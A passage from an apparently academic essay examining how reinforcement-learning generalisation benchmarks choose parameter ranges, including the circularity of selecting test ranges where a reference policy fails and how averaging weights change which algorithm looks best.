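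The 63.4 is also suspect. A car that always pushes right, instead of rocking back and forth, fails at the default setting. According to the task's update rule, it still climbs the hill in about 60% of R's settings, where the push is strong enough relative to gravity. Three other combinations of algorithm and network with a Default score of 0.0 scored between 60 and 66 on Interpolation. They may all have learned to do little more than push right.

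Reporting DR, DE and RE separately would avoid these problems and require no new runs, but Packer and colleagues' tables give only the combined score.

### Values seen separately and values seen together

Kirk and colleagues set out the alternatives more systematically. For each parameter, a designer can train on a single value, a small set of values or a whole range, and then test inside or outside what the agent saw in training. The training region is a box, as in R, if the designer chooses independently for each parameter, but it takes a different shape if the value of one parameter restricts the value of another.

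In their example, training either varies friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or varies gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. They call a test with both at 0.5 *combinatorial interpolation*, because the agent has trained on each value separately but never on the two together. A test with friction at 0.2 is extrapolation.

They define the new combinations as those inside the convex hull of the training region, which is the smallest region without dents that contains it. This doesn't quite match their own examples. The hull of those two lines is a triangle containing only settings where friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, so it excludes both friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 and friction 0.5 with gravity 0.9. They mean the rectangle of friction and gravity values that the agent has seen separately.

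A designer can also train on two disjoint ranges of a parameter and test in the gap between them. Packer and colleagues ran such a test, though they did not describe it that way. In the pair ER, the agent trains on the corners, and every parameter of every test setting lies between its two training intervals. None of their scores uses the result, which would show whether training on extreme values prepares an agent for intermediate ones.

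Kirk and colleagues expect filling in a continuous range to be the easiest of these tests, new combinations to be harder, and values beyond the range to be harder still. Training on more settings helps, but more practice on the same settings helps only up to a point. They consider training on a single setting and testing on many so demanding that benchmarks of this kind use only visual changes, such as new colours or camera angles. For values beyond the range, they see "no reason to expect a policy to generalise correctly" without built-in knowledge or some way to adapt.

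This is too pessimistic as a rule for physical parameters. DR and DE are the single-setting test with changed physics, and A2C agents trained only on the default pole still balanced most of the poles in E, because much the same behaviour works for nearly all of them. A policy carries over less well the more the right behaviour changes with the parameter.

### Three training regions for CartPole

Benjamins and colleagues tested this scheme on CartPole, varying the pole length and the update interval, which is the time between actions. They used three training regions. In the widest, both parameters varied freely within a rectangle. In the other two, one parameter varied while the other stayed within a narrow band or, in the most restricted case, at a single value. They sampled 1,000 settings from each region and trained C51 agents for 100,000 steps with ten random seeds. One type of agent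 was context-blind, and the other saw extra values describing the setting.

Both types of agent did fairly well inside the rectangle. When trained on the whole of it, they also handled fairly large areas beyond it, especially the informed agents. Long update intervals combined with extreme pole lengths were the hardest. Neither type succeeded reliably on values outside the training ranges or on combinations of values it had seen only separately.

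A wider training region was not always better. The informed agents solved more of the settings with long update intervals than the context-blind agents did, and their advantage was greatest after training on the narrowest region. Benjamins and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since they expected agents trained on a larger region to generalise further. The result may be due to all agents having the same 100,000 training steps, which gave those trained on a narrow region more practice on each setting. It is also unclear what the informed agents saw, because the paper names pole length and gravity as the added values, although this experiment varied pole length and update interval.

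CartPole's equations suggest that agents may fail on new combinations of parameters because those combinations fall outside the training range. The difficulty of balancing the pole depends on how much a lean grows between one action and the next, which depends on the product $\lambda\tau$. Here $\tau$ is the update interval and $\lambda$ is the rate at which the pole falls, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt{l}$ for a pole of length $l$. Halving the length multiplies the product by 1.4, doubling the interval multiplies it by 2, and doing both multiplies it by 2.8. An agent that has met short poles and long intervals only separately has never met a product more than twice the original, so the combined test is outside its training range for $\lambda\tau$, even though the length and the interval are each within it.

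Other new combinations are no harder than the hardest ones in training. With a pole four times as long and an interval twice as long, a lean grows by the same amount per step as in the default task. A fair account of the experiment would separate the new combinations that are harder than anything in training from the rest. It would also need specialists, because no agent can keep the pole up when the interval is long enough and the pole short enough.

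### Outside the range in which parameters?

If a setting can be inside the training range in one description and outside it in another, as in the CartPole example, labels such as "extrapolation" may describe the designer's choice of parameters more than the task.

In Pendulum, a long, light rod from E has both its length and its mass outside R's intervals, so two parameters are extrapolating. But the effect of a torque on the rod depends on $ml^2$, which ranges from 0.42 to 1.95 in R and from 0.78 to 1.69 among the long, light rods in E. If the designers had listed length and $ml^2$ as the two parameters, only the length of these rods would be outside R's range. Kirk and colleagues' count of extrapolating factors would drop from two to one, though the rods would be unchanged.

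Buckingham's π theorem states that a relation between $n$ physical quantities, measured in units of mass, length and time, can be rewritten as a relation between $n-3$ dimensionless numbers. Two systems with the same dimensionless numbers behave alike, apart from scale. Girard (2023) applied this to control in *Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem* and concluded that a policy can be transferred between systems that are similar in this sense. For a pendulum with a limited motor, the most important of these numbers is the torque limit divided by $mgl$.

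Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025), in *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem*, tried this with trained policies and real hardware. They computed a policy for one simulated pendulum, then varied the mass, length and torque limit from a tenth to ten times their original values. They tested the policy both unchanged and with its inputs and outputs rescaled to suit each new pendulum. For a rod ten times as heavy with ten times the torque limit, rescaling means multiplying each torque by ten. On every pendulum with the same dimensionless numbers as the original, the rescaled policy earned exactly the original reward. On the others, it was no longer optimal but still did better than the unchanged policy.

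The results held on a real pendulum, with a policy trained with SAC for 30,000 steps in simulation, and on HalfCheetah, with mass and leg length between half and double their normal values. Two robots are exactly similar, though, only if the stiffness and damping of each joint and the inertia of the motors scale along with the mass and leg length. A benchmark that changes only the density of the torso therefore produces no similar pairs.

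A rod with ten times the mass of the training rod is far outside the training range by the usual definitions, but for the rescaled policy it was the same problem. It was a different problem for the unchanged policy, whose torques were ten times too small. Whether a setting is new therefore depends partly on the form of the policy's inputs and outputs, and the rescaling requires knowing the mass, length and gravity. Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith (2025) build the rescaling into training in *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes*. They report that agents trained on a single pendulum or a single cart and pole stayed robust when the constants shifted, provided that the agents could observe the constants. A context-blind agent cannot use this method, and gets the benefit only when two settings share the same update rule in the units it already sees,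 as some combinations of gravity, mass and length do.

Distance from the training settings can be measured in dimensionless numbers instead of hand-picked parameters. Pascoa and colleagues define such a distance, which is zero when two systems are similar. But Charvet and colleagues point out that the set of dimensionless numbers is not unique, because multiplying them together or raising them to powers gives another valid set. So although the physics determines whether two settings are equivalent, the distance between non-equivalent settings still depends on which set someone chooses.

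Some boundaries between settings stay in the same place whatever parameters a designer uses to describe the system. Girard calls a region of settings where the condition of exact similarity can be relaxed a *regime*. Pascoa and colleagues' pendulum has one. Where the motor was stronger than the policy needed, the rescaled policy still earned the original reward because it never used the extra torque. The 2018 benchmark crosses a sharper boundary, between rods that need a swing and the shortest, lightest ones in E, which do not.

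## What it means to choose ranges until a policy fails

Packer and colleagues set the edges of R and E by watching where a trained policy broke down. The 2019 revision of their paper describes the ranges as "chosen by hand so that a policy trained on D struggles" in R and fails in E. In a footnote to the first version, from October 2018, they specify that the reference policy was trained with PPO on D, and that it struggles "quite a bit" at the vertices of R's box and fails completely at the most extreme vertices of E's boxes.

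For Pendulum, R's vertices, or corners, are the four rods whose length and mass are each 0.75 or 1.25, and E's outermost corners are the four rods whose length and mass are each 0.5 or 1.5. CartPole and Hopper each have eight corners for R and eight outermost corners for E. For Hopper, the rule therefore concerns sixteen specific parameter settings, whereas the benchmark's scores average over random draws from inside the boxes, most of which are far from the corners. With three parameters, only one E episode in eight has all three values in the outer half of their intervals.

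The footnote does not specify a success rate for "struggles", the network type, the number of training runs, or whether the policy had to fail at every outer corner or only at some. On MountainCar the policy almost certainly did not fail at all of them, because a strong push makes the hill easy. On Pendulum, PPO with the feed-forward network never controlled even the default rod, so it could not have started failing only at the edge of R. Packer and colleagues may have used the recurrent network there, or judged the policy by reward instead of success.

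The designers probably started from round numbers and used the policy's failures as a rough check. Pendulum's length and mass, Acrobot's length, mass and moment of inertia, and Hopper's torso density all vary by 25% in R and 50% in E. If the designers had widened each range separately until PPO failed, these six parameters would be unlikely to share the same two percentages.

### The circularity argument

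In the introduction to the first version, Packer and colleagues write that their results "confirm that extrapolation is more difficult than interpolation". The selection rule invites an obvious objection to this, which runs as follows:

1. Packer and colleagues chose E so that a policy trained on D would fail there.
2. An experiment cannot discover an outcome that its designers imposed by selection.
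3. Therefore, the size of the fall from D to E is little evidence about deep reinforcement learning in general.

Premise 1 is true, but it covers fewer results than it seems to. The rule applies only to PPO trained on D and tested at the corners of R and E, so it affects DR and DE. These are two of the three success rates in the Extrapolation score, so the selection affects that score too. The rule does not apply to RR and RE, which involve agents trained on R, or to A2C, which was not the reference algorithm.

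RR remains fairly informative when ranges are chosen this way, because the failure of a policy trained on D at the corners of R doesn't determine whether training on R would fix the problem. It did on HalfCheetah, where PPO succeeded in 96.6% of episodes when trained and tested on D and in 95.0% when trained and tested on R. The ranges weren't chosen to produce that result. The choice of ranges partly affects RE, since a robot that defeats a policy trained on D will often be harder for an agent trained on R as well.

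The rule also did not tightly determine how far scores fell. Under the same rule, PPO's Extrapolation score is 10.4% on Hopper, 38.5% on HalfCheetah and 90.2% on MountainCar. CartPole stayed easy too, although the PPO policy may still have failed completely at a few corners of its parameter range. Applying the rule loosely makes the drop in score less circular but more arbitrary, because its size then depends on where the designers happened to stop.

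Premise 2 rules out treating a policy's failure as a discovery, but it is too strong as it stands. The range width at which a policy fails can be a real measurement, just as the letter size at which a patient starts misreading an eye chart measures their eyesight. A designer could fix a success rate of, say, 50%, widen one parameter at a time until the policy falls to that rate, and report the width. If the Hopper policy fell to 50% after a 20% change in motor power, and the CartPole policy did so only when pole mass was several times the default, the results would show which changes a policy tolerates. The published ranges can't be read this way, because the footnote gives no fixed success rate and the widths look rounded.

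The conclusion therefore holds in a limited form. The benchmark shows that a PPO policy trained on D fails at some settings not very far from the default, but it does not show how common such settings are in any population that matters. The finding that "extrapolation is more difficult than interpolation" was close to a design requirement. Comparisons between algorithms are more reliable, because every algorithm faces the same E.

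### Why a designer needs some failures

Packer and colleagues can fairly reply that a benchmark is no use for comparing methods if they all pass or all fail. Its designers have to find parameter ranges where scores differ, and watching where a trained policy fails is an easy way to do that.

Designers can also set a benchmark's difficulty so that agents succeed. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the difficulty of *Procgen*, a suite of video games with generated levels, was calibrated so that baseline agents make significant progress within 200 million time steps. The suite also has an easy setting that cuts the required computing by roughly a factor of eight. Because the difficulty was chosen so that the baseline agents would learn, presenting their ability to learn the games as a discovery would be just as circular as presenting a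 policy's failure on ranges chosen to make it fail.

The reply justifies looking for a discriminating range. It does not make the difference measured in that range a property of the methods, as a small example shows. Suppose a single parameter varies, and measure every setting by its distance from the default. Policy A succeeds at every setting within a distance of 1 and fails beyond it. Policy B succeeds within 1.5. If test settings are uniform over a range of half-width $w$, a policy with reach $r$ scores

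$$\min\left(1, \frac{r}{w}\right).$$

| Half-width of test range | A | B | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 1.5 | 67% | 100% | 33 points |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 10 | 10% | 15% | 5 points |

The policies are the same in every row. B's advantage is zero while the range includes only values that A can handle. It is largest when the range ends at the limit of what B can handle, then shrinks towards zero as the range extends further into values where both policies fail.

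Now let the designer widen the range until A's score has dropped to some level $s$, no higher than two thirds. The half-width is then $1/s$, B scores $1.5s$, and B's advantage is $s/2$. A designer who stops when A is down to 50% will report a lead of 25 points, and one who presses on to 10% will report 5. The decision about how badly the reference policy should do settles the size of the difference before anyone tests B. (B's score remains 1.5 times A's at every width from 1.5 upwards, so in this example the ratio is a sounder thing to report than the difference. Better still would be the two reaches, which involve no choice of width.)

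### Choosing against one algorithm

The scores depend on the choice of reference policy as well as the stopping point. Suppose we build R and E by the 2018 method, using the same two policies. If A is the reference, R ends at a distance of 1, the limit of A's reach, and E might run from 1 to 2. Both policies score 100% on R, but on E, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. If B is the reference, R ends at 1.5 and E runs from 1.5 to 2. Both policies then score 0% on E, and B leads only on R, where it scores 100% and A scores 67%.

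Researchers who build tests for language models have studied this bias more closely than those who build simulators. They often discard questions that existing models answer correctly, which is a direct form of selection by failure. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four question sets against each of 18 models in turn. Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for nearly all models. On one set, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, no model exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But the ranking of models changed with the choice of filter, and a model tested on questions filtered against its own base model typically fell several places and never rose.

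Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, explains why the bias runs in that direction. Suppose designers keep a question if fewer than half of a panel of models solve it. One model's answer affects the decision only when the other models' results leave the question at the threshold, and then the question is kept only if that model fails it. A model's own vote can therefore never raise its score on the remaining questions, provided the same answers are used for selection and scoring. Using random panels on a set of programming tasks, Li measured a penalty of 4.07 percentage points with eight models on the panel and 0.39 with 96. Li calls scoring models on items chosen with their own outputs a form of circular analysis.

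In 2018, PPO was in effect the only algorithm whose failures determined the ranges. Three of the six algorithms that Packer and colleagues compared are PPO or build on it. Li found that relatives of the models on a selection panel also score lower, though not by much. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, members of that family outside the panel scored about 0.7 points lower, relative to comparable models from other families, than they did with a more mixed panel.

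The published scores don't clearly show whether PPO suffered, because the differences between it and A2C nearly cancel across tasks. With the feed-forward network, and leaving out Pendulum, which PPO failed to learn, A2C has the higher Extrapolation score on three of five tasks. It leads by 7.4 points on CartPole and by about 2 on each of Acrobot and HalfCheetah. PPO leads by 8.7 on Hopper, where A2C had barely learned to hop, and by 0.5 on MountainCar.

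One reason to expect less bias from ranges than from filtered questions is that a filter accepts or rejects each question separately, so it can select one model's peculiar mistakes. Setting Hopper's ranges means choosing only twelve numbers, the inner and outer limits of three parameters, and every setting between those limits is included whether or not PPO fails on it. Still, twelve numbers are enough to place a boundary just past the settings one policy can handle.

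#### Held-out references and several references

The simplest remedy is to choose the ranges with an algorithm that is not being compared. Suppose that algorithms A and B each succeed on 60% of the candidate settings and that their failures are unrelated. If the designers keep only the settings on which A fails, A scores 0% and B 60%, although they are equally good. If the designers instead use a third algorithm, whose failures are unrelated to those of A and B, both score 60%, so the comparison is fair but the test is no harder than the full set of candidate settings. Using a third algorithm makes the test harder only to the extent that other algorithms fail on the same settings, and shared failure is a more defensible meaning of "difficult" than failure by PPO. The third algorithm must also be about equally different from each algorithm under comparison, so an agent trained with a close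 variant of PPO would be a poor choice.

Using several references dilutes the peculiarities of each, as Li's larger panels did. Phang and colleagues suggest an ensemble for the same reason, and they advise against measuring the difficulty of a filtered test with the model that did the filtering. They also warn that an ensemble would not fix another problem. Whichever model did the filtering, their filters kept a disproportionate share of questions on which human annotators disagreed about the answer. Impossible settings cause a similar problem in a simulator. Every reference policy fails on them, so adding references never removes them, and the designer needs evidence that at least one policy can succeed in a given setting.

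It takes less work to set the ranges first and then check them with several agents. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark of 37 generated decision tasks, describes its four preset difficulty ranges as "benchmark design choices". It tested four quite different agents on all of them, including a PPO agent and two language models. Every agent did worse at each step up in difficulty, so the order of the levels does not depend on one agent's weaknesses. The size of the drop does depend on the agent, since PPO lost 83% of its success rate between the easiest and hardest levels and the most robust of the four lost 53%.

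### KAGE-Bench and its pilot sweep

Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) also let a PPO agent's failures guide the design of *KAGE-Bench*, and were more explicit about it than Packer and colleagues had been eight years earlier. Their task is a side-scrolling platform game in which the agent sees a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels and has to run and jump its way to a distance of 490 units. In a pilot sweep, they varied how the game is drawn and recorded the performance of only one type of agent, PPO with an image network that processes one frame at a time. From the results they picked 34 pairs of training and test configurations and sorted them into six suites. The two configurations in a pair differ in one aspect of the picture, such as its hue or the number of light sources.

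They kept some pairs with mild gaps alongside those chosen for failure, as sanity checks to distinguish an agent that generalises badly from one that cannot play. For each pair they trained ten agents for 25 million steps and recorded each agent's best success rate at any point in training, separately for the two configurations.

| Suite | Pairs | Success, training picture | Success, test picture | Relative fall |
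|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters (hue, brightness, noise) | 9 | 83% | 11% | 86.8% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 82% | 16% | 80.5% |
| Layout colour | 1 | 86% | 32% | 62.8% |
| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% | 53.3% |
| Distractors | 6 | 81% | 56% | 30.9% |
| Agent's appearance | 5 | 76% | 60% | 21.1% |

The drops are large, and measuring each agent at its best moment probably understates them. Under the filters, the agents still covered most of the distance but seldom finished. They reached the goal much less often than a policy that ignores the picture and always presses right and jump. That policy succeeds 59% of the time, though with a far worse return because jumping loses points.

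The order of the suites is less solid, since it depends on which pairs Cherepanov and colleagues kept. Layout's rank rests on a single pair. In five of the background suite's pairs, the agent trains on a plain black background, and success falls by 92% to 99% in relative terms. In the other five it trains on photographs or several colours, and success falls by at most 19%. If the suite contained only the first five, its average fall would be about 96%, larger than that of the filters, and background would be the hardest change. The easy pairs show that much of the apparent difficulty of a new background comes from having trained on black, and a designer who searched only for failures would have discarded them.

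Cherepanov and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They describe the 34 pairs as a reference subset without a fixed ranking of difficulty, and they attribute the order of the suites to this benchmark and this family of agents. They also tried other methods on the pairs that were hardest in the sweep. PPO trained on pictures with randomly coloured patches did better than plain PPO on seven of eight. With seven distractors that looked exactly like the agent, success rose from 6% to 34%, but under a reversed hue it rose only from 1% to 3%. Some improvement was to be expected, since plain PPO had done worst on these pairs. The hue result is more informative because a method not used to select the pairs also failed there, although that method is closely related to plain PPO. Four other methods never learned the game, so their results can't be used to judge the pairs.

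The comparison with the 2018 benchmark is limited because KAGE-Bench varies the images but not the physics. The game's dynamics and rewards are identical within every pair, so a player who knew the true positions of everything would score the same in both configurations. A fall in score must come from how the agent responds to the picture, or from a picture that hides something the agent needs, as seven identical distractors might. Choosing ranges until a policy fails cannot make the jumps impossible. Packer and colleagues changed the control problem itself when they widened a range of masses or push forces, so a failure at a corner could also mean that the setting was unsolvable.

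## How the chosen variation changes which algorithm looks best

Widening a range can increase or reduce one method's lead over another. If each method does better in some settings, the choice of settings can also decide which one leads. In the 2018 benchmark, for example, EPOpt, a training method built for varied physics, beat ordinary PPO on average but lost to it on several tasks.

### Training on the worst tenth

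Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, wanted policies that would survive the move from a simulator to a robot whose mass and friction nobody knows exactly. They draw settings $c$ from a distribution and look for the policy with the best average return over the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of them:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[J_c(\pi) \mid J_c(\pi) \le y\right], \qquad P\left(J_c(\pi) \le y\right) = \epsilon.$$

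Here $J_c(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in setting $c$, and the policy earns $y$ or less in a fraction $\epsilon$ of settings. With $\epsilon = 1$ the measure is the ordinary average, and as $\epsilon$ shrinks it approaches the worst-case return. Suppose one policy earns 100 in nine settings out of ten and 0 in the tenth, while another earns 70 everywhere. The first has the higher ordinary average, 90 against 70, but with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the second scores higher, 70 against 0.

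The method plays one episode in each of 240 sampled settings, keeps the 24 episodes with the lowest returns, and trains on only those with an ordinary learning algorithm. Starting this way made training unstable, because a policy that learns only from its failures sees few examples of good behaviour. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore use all the episodes for the first 100 rounds. Because each setting gets only one episode, the worst tenth also includes easy settings in which the policy had an unlucky start.

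The Hopper varies in torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia, with torso masses from 3 to 9 around a mean of 6. Hoppers trained with a single torso mass fell over when that mass changed slightly. The table gives the returns of four training methods over a grid of settings.

| Training | Mean | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average setting only | 1,710 | 414 | 1,323 | 3,272 |
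| All sampled settings ($\epsilon = 1$) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 3,461 | 3,604 |
| Worst tenth ($\epsilon = 0.1$) | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,286 | 3,396 |
| Worst twentieth ($\epsilon = 0.05$) | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,939 | 3,083 |

Most of the gain in the mean comes from varying the settings at all. Training on the worst tenth then lowers the mean by 5% but more than doubles the 10th percentile. The method that looks best therefore depends on the statistic used, and with a success rate it would also depend on the threshold. If success meant a return above 2,800, training on the worst tenth would succeed in at least 90% of cases, compared with 50% to 75% for training on everything. With a threshold of 3,400, the figures would be under 10% and over 50%.

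### One set of numbers, two headlines

Packer and colleagues combined EPOpt with both PPO and A2C, using 100 episodes per round. The table shows success rates, in percent, for PPO with the feed-forward network, both with and without EPOpt.

| Task | Interpolation, PPO | Interpolation, EPOpt-PPO | Extrapolation, PPO | Extrapolation, EPOpt-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 72.8 | 69.2 | 64.9 | 65.1 |
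| CartPole | 100.0 | 99.5 | 86.2 | 73.6 |
| MountainCar | 84.1 | 84.9 | 90.2 | 87.4 |
| Pendulum | 31.8 | 77.3 | 0.0 | 54.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 95.0 | 99.3 | 38.5 | 53.4 |
| Hopper | 39.7 | 80.8 | 10.4 | 21.4 |
| Average | 70.6 | 85.2 | 48.4 | 59.3 |

Pendulum and Hopper account for 99% of EPOpt-PPO's lead in average Interpolation. EPOpt-PPO extrapolated worse than plain PPO on CartPole, and on Hopper's default setting it succeeded in only 58.6% of episodes, against 85.5% for PPO. The standard deviation of that success rate is 47.5 percentage points, which is consistent with two runs that failed completely and three that nearly always succeeded.

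The Pendulum result probably has little to do with robustness. When both methods trained and tested on the default rod, EPOpt-PPO scored 100% and PPO scored 0%. The default version has only one setting, so EPOpt-PPO had no difficult settings to concentrate on, only difficult starting positions. The methods also differed in other ways. For each update, PPO collected trajectories of 128 to 512 steps, while EPOpt-PPO collected 100 whole episodes, or 20,000 steps on Pendulum. EPOpt-PPO's grid of learning rates was also ten times higher. The same differences apply on Hopper, and EPOpt-PPO trained on all its episodes, rather than only the worst tenth, for the first 10,000 of 15,000. A run with the same large batches and $\epsilon$ fixed at 1 would isolate the effect of training on the worst tenth, but the published tables contain no such run.

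The first version of the paper and the 2019 revision draw different conclusions from these numbers. The first reports that EPOpt-PPO improved on PPO in both Interpolation and Extrapolation, and that the general-purpose algorithms "are only outperformed by EPOpt when it is combined with PPO". The revision's key finding is that general-purpose algorithms generalise better than the schemes designed for generalisation.

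Each conclusion is partly right. EPOpt-PPO has the best average Interpolation score. Plain A2C has the best average Extrapolation score, 63.7 against 59.3 for EPOpt-PPO. Without Pendulum, the Extrapolation averages are 60.2 for EPOpt-PPO, 58.4 for A2C and 58.0 for PPO, so A2C's lead depends on that one task. The revision's finding does hold for the other specialised methods, which did far worse than A2C, but they mostly failed to learn the tasks. EPOpt on top of A2C succeeded in only 2.5% of default episodes, possibly because it used 100 episodes per round and so updated its policy only about 150 times during training.

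RL², which adapts through a memory of earlier steps, also scored lower when its memory covered more episodes. Built on A2C, it averaged 65.2% on Interpolation with a memory of one episode, 46.3% with two and 41.1% with five. A2C with an ordinary recurrent network averaged 72.2%. The table supports the conclusion that most of the specialised schemes learned less within 15,000 episodes than the algorithms they were built on, but it does not support a general ranking of robust, adaptive and ordinary training.

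#### Variation that leaves an adaptive method nothing to gain

An adaptive method can outperform a context-blind one only where knowing the setting would help. On CartPole's R version it could not do so, because context-blind policies already succeeded in every episode. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this room for improvement directly as *predictive headroom*, the amount by which an ideal predictor of the next state improves when given the hidden setting as well as the current state and action.

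In one example, a hidden wind pushes an agent around a small grid. Averaged evenly over the grid, knowing the wind would improve a predictor by 0.87 nats (a unit of information). This possible gain, or headroom, was only 0.08 nats on the states that a randomly moving agent visited. Part of the drop came from which states the agent visited, but most came from its position already revealing the wind. Moving the agent to a random position every ten steps raised the headroom to 0.41 nats, and doing so every two steps raised it to 0.72, with the same range of winds. In a second example, where actions fail with a hidden probability, the headroom was about 0.06 nats because the settings differed little to begin with.

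Smirnov and colleagues warn that widening the parameter range does not reliably fix either problem. They trained no policies, and their measure concerns one-step prediction, so it can't show which agent would score higher. But it gives one reason a method that infers the setting might tie with one that ignores it.

### A separate agent for every setting

Algorithms can also be compared by whether they can learn each setting separately. In *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022) argue that a task such as "control a traffic light" covers a large family of decision problems, while researchers usually train and test on one or a few of them. The team trained a new agent for each setting and averaged the results over the family.

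They built their families from grids of hand-picked values:

- **CartPole** has 576 settings, from four pole lengths, four cart masses, four pole masses, three push forces and three strengths of gravity.
- **Pendulum** has 180 settings, from six masses, six lengths and five strengths of gravity.
- **HalfCheetah** has 120 settings, from five strengths of gravity, six torso masses and four levels of friction.

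On default CartPole, all four algorithms tested had the best possible score of 1.0: PPO; its predecessor, TRPO; DQN, which learns the value of each action; and ARS, which searches at random for good policy weights. Over the 576 settings, PPO ranked first, followed by TRPO, DQN and ARS. PPO reached the optimal score in 61% of settings and TRPO in 56%. On Pendulum, TRPO ranked first at the default setting, but SAC ranked first over the family. On HalfCheetah, the top two stayed the same, but PPO and TD3, a relative of SAC, swapped third and fourth place.

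All four algorithms struggled on about 17% of the CartPole settings. The equations imply that no algorithm could have solved many of these. In 57 settings, the push is so strong for the short pole or light cart that the first push, in either direction, tips the pole past 12 degrees by the second step. Another 64 combine the weakest push with a heavy cart and normal or doubled gravity, so the push can correct a lean of at most one degree, and most episodes start with more. Together these make up 21% of the family. When all settings are weighted equally, those that every algorithm fails shrink the differences between the algorithms' averages but don't change their order.

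The traffic experiment used 164 intersections modelled on Salt Lake City, weighted by how common each type is. The score is the average delay per vehicle divided by the delay under an untuned fixed-time controller, so lower is better. IPPO, a version of PPO for traffic signals, had scored 0.84 on a single intersection in Ingolstadt, Germany, but over the 164 intersections it scored 1.7, the worst of the six methods and 70% more delay than the untuned controller. A tuned fixed-time controller and Max pressure, a hand-written rule that responds to the traffic waiting in each direction, beat all four learning methods. Jayawardana and colleagues say this is evidence about evaluation and should not count against reinforcement learning for traffic control.

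#### What carries over to a single policy

Jayawardana and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of whether one policy can handle every setting. Their agents never face an unfamiliar pole, so poor scores cannot come from an agent not knowing its setting or from a change between training and testing. This leaves difficulty and imperfect learning as the possible causes. An algorithm could do well in their test by learning each pole separately and still produce policies that fail on any other pole. The CartPole result therefore does not show whether PPO or DQN produces policies that generalise better.

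The experiment does matter for judging generalists, because weak specialists make a generalist's optimality gap look too small. In the CartPole family, specialists trained by PPO fell short of the optimal score in 39% of settings, and those trained by ARS did much worse overall. It is safer to measure the gap against the best specialist from several algorithms, or against a bound derived from the physics.

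The choice of default also matters when testing a single policy. In a preliminary experiment with five pendulums, the standard one, with length and mass of 1, was the easiest. A policy trained on it and tested on the other four would face a harder task each time, so its drop in score would partly reflect that extra difficulty.

### The same robot in different benchmarks

Benchmarks also differ in more than masses and lengths. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compared algorithms on three versions of Hopper: the usual Gym task, where an episode stops when the robot topples; the same task without the early stop; and the version from the DeepMind Control Suite, another standard collection of control tasks. The Control Suite version has an extra segment and joint in the torso, a reward between 0 and 1 per step, and no early stop, so a fallen robot can lie on the ground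 earning nothing until step 1,000.

The four algorithms tested were all originally published with results on the Gym version. SAC learns without a model of the physics, while MBPO and ALM learn one and use it in training. DIAYN ignores the reward and tries to learn a set of behaviours that are easy to tell apart.

On the Gym version of Hopper, in which a one-legged robot has to hop forward, MBPO and ALM, which both learn a model, did as well as SAC or better. On the DeepMind version, SAC struggled, and MBPO and ALM earned no reward at all. Whether learning a model looked useful therefore depended on which version was used. Removing the early stop from the Gym version hurt MBPO but barely affected SAC or ALM, so the early stop cannot explain the whole difference. TD-MPC2, another method that learns a model, does well on the DeepMind version, so not all such methods fail there.

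In DIAYN's original publication, the Gym Hopper learned a variety of moving skills. With the same algorithm, the DeepMind version learned distinct static poses, moving into each one and staying there. Poses on the ground are easy to tell apart, and nothing prevents the robot from holding them if episodes don't end early. The moving skills that seemed to be a property of the algorithm therefore depended partly on the rule for ending episodes.

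The comparison is limited because the two Hoppers differ in body, reward and termination, and the experiment isolates only the effect of termination. Voelcker and colleagues also kept the algorithms' published hyperparameters, which suited Gym, though moderate tuning did not fix the poor results of MBPO or ALM. They ran 30 random seeds, so luck is unlikely to explain a difference between good scores and zero.

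Voelcker and colleagues conclude that researchers should justify their choice of benchmark as carefully as their choice of algorithm. They propose a minimum requirement that an algorithm that does well on one benchmark should also do well on others that represent similar objectives. Researchers would then need to test whether tasks that share a label such as "legged robot" belong together. The paper calls for grouping tasks by measurable properties, such as how hard a task is to explore, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to do this in general. The requirement may also be too strong, since two tasks with the same objective can pose different learning problems, and a method that solves only one of them is still useful for that one.

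The argument also applies to parameter ranges. Packer and colleagues' Hopper is another version, with its own measure of success. EPOpt-PPO's 80.8% applies to that robot and those ranges, and can be extended to "hopping" in general only if other versions give similar results. The return table from Rajeswaran and colleagues is consistent with it on one point, that the worst-tenth method greatly reduces failures, although their Hopper varies in different parameters.

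### The weights inside an average

An average over settings always contains weights. If setting $i$ has weight $p_i$ and an algorithm scores $s_i$ there, its overall score is

$$\sum_i p_i s_i.$$

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* that a plain average over environments amounts to assuming that they are all equally likely. Drawing a parameter uniformly from a range likewise gives equal weight to every value in the range and no weight to values outside it.

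The difference between the average scores of algorithms A and B is $\sum_i p_i (a_i - b_i)$, where $p_i$ is the weight on setting $i$ and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the algorithms' scores in that setting. If A is at least as good as B in every setting, no choice of weights can put B ahead. If each is better in some settings, the weights determine which one leads. Suppose A succeeds on 90% of episodes with poles longer than 0.35 but only 40% with shorter ones, while B succeeds on 70% of both. When lengths are drawn uniformly from 0.25 to 0.75, 20% of the poles are short, and A leads by 80% to 70%. When the range is extended down to 0.05, 43% of the poles are short, and B leads by 70% to 69%.

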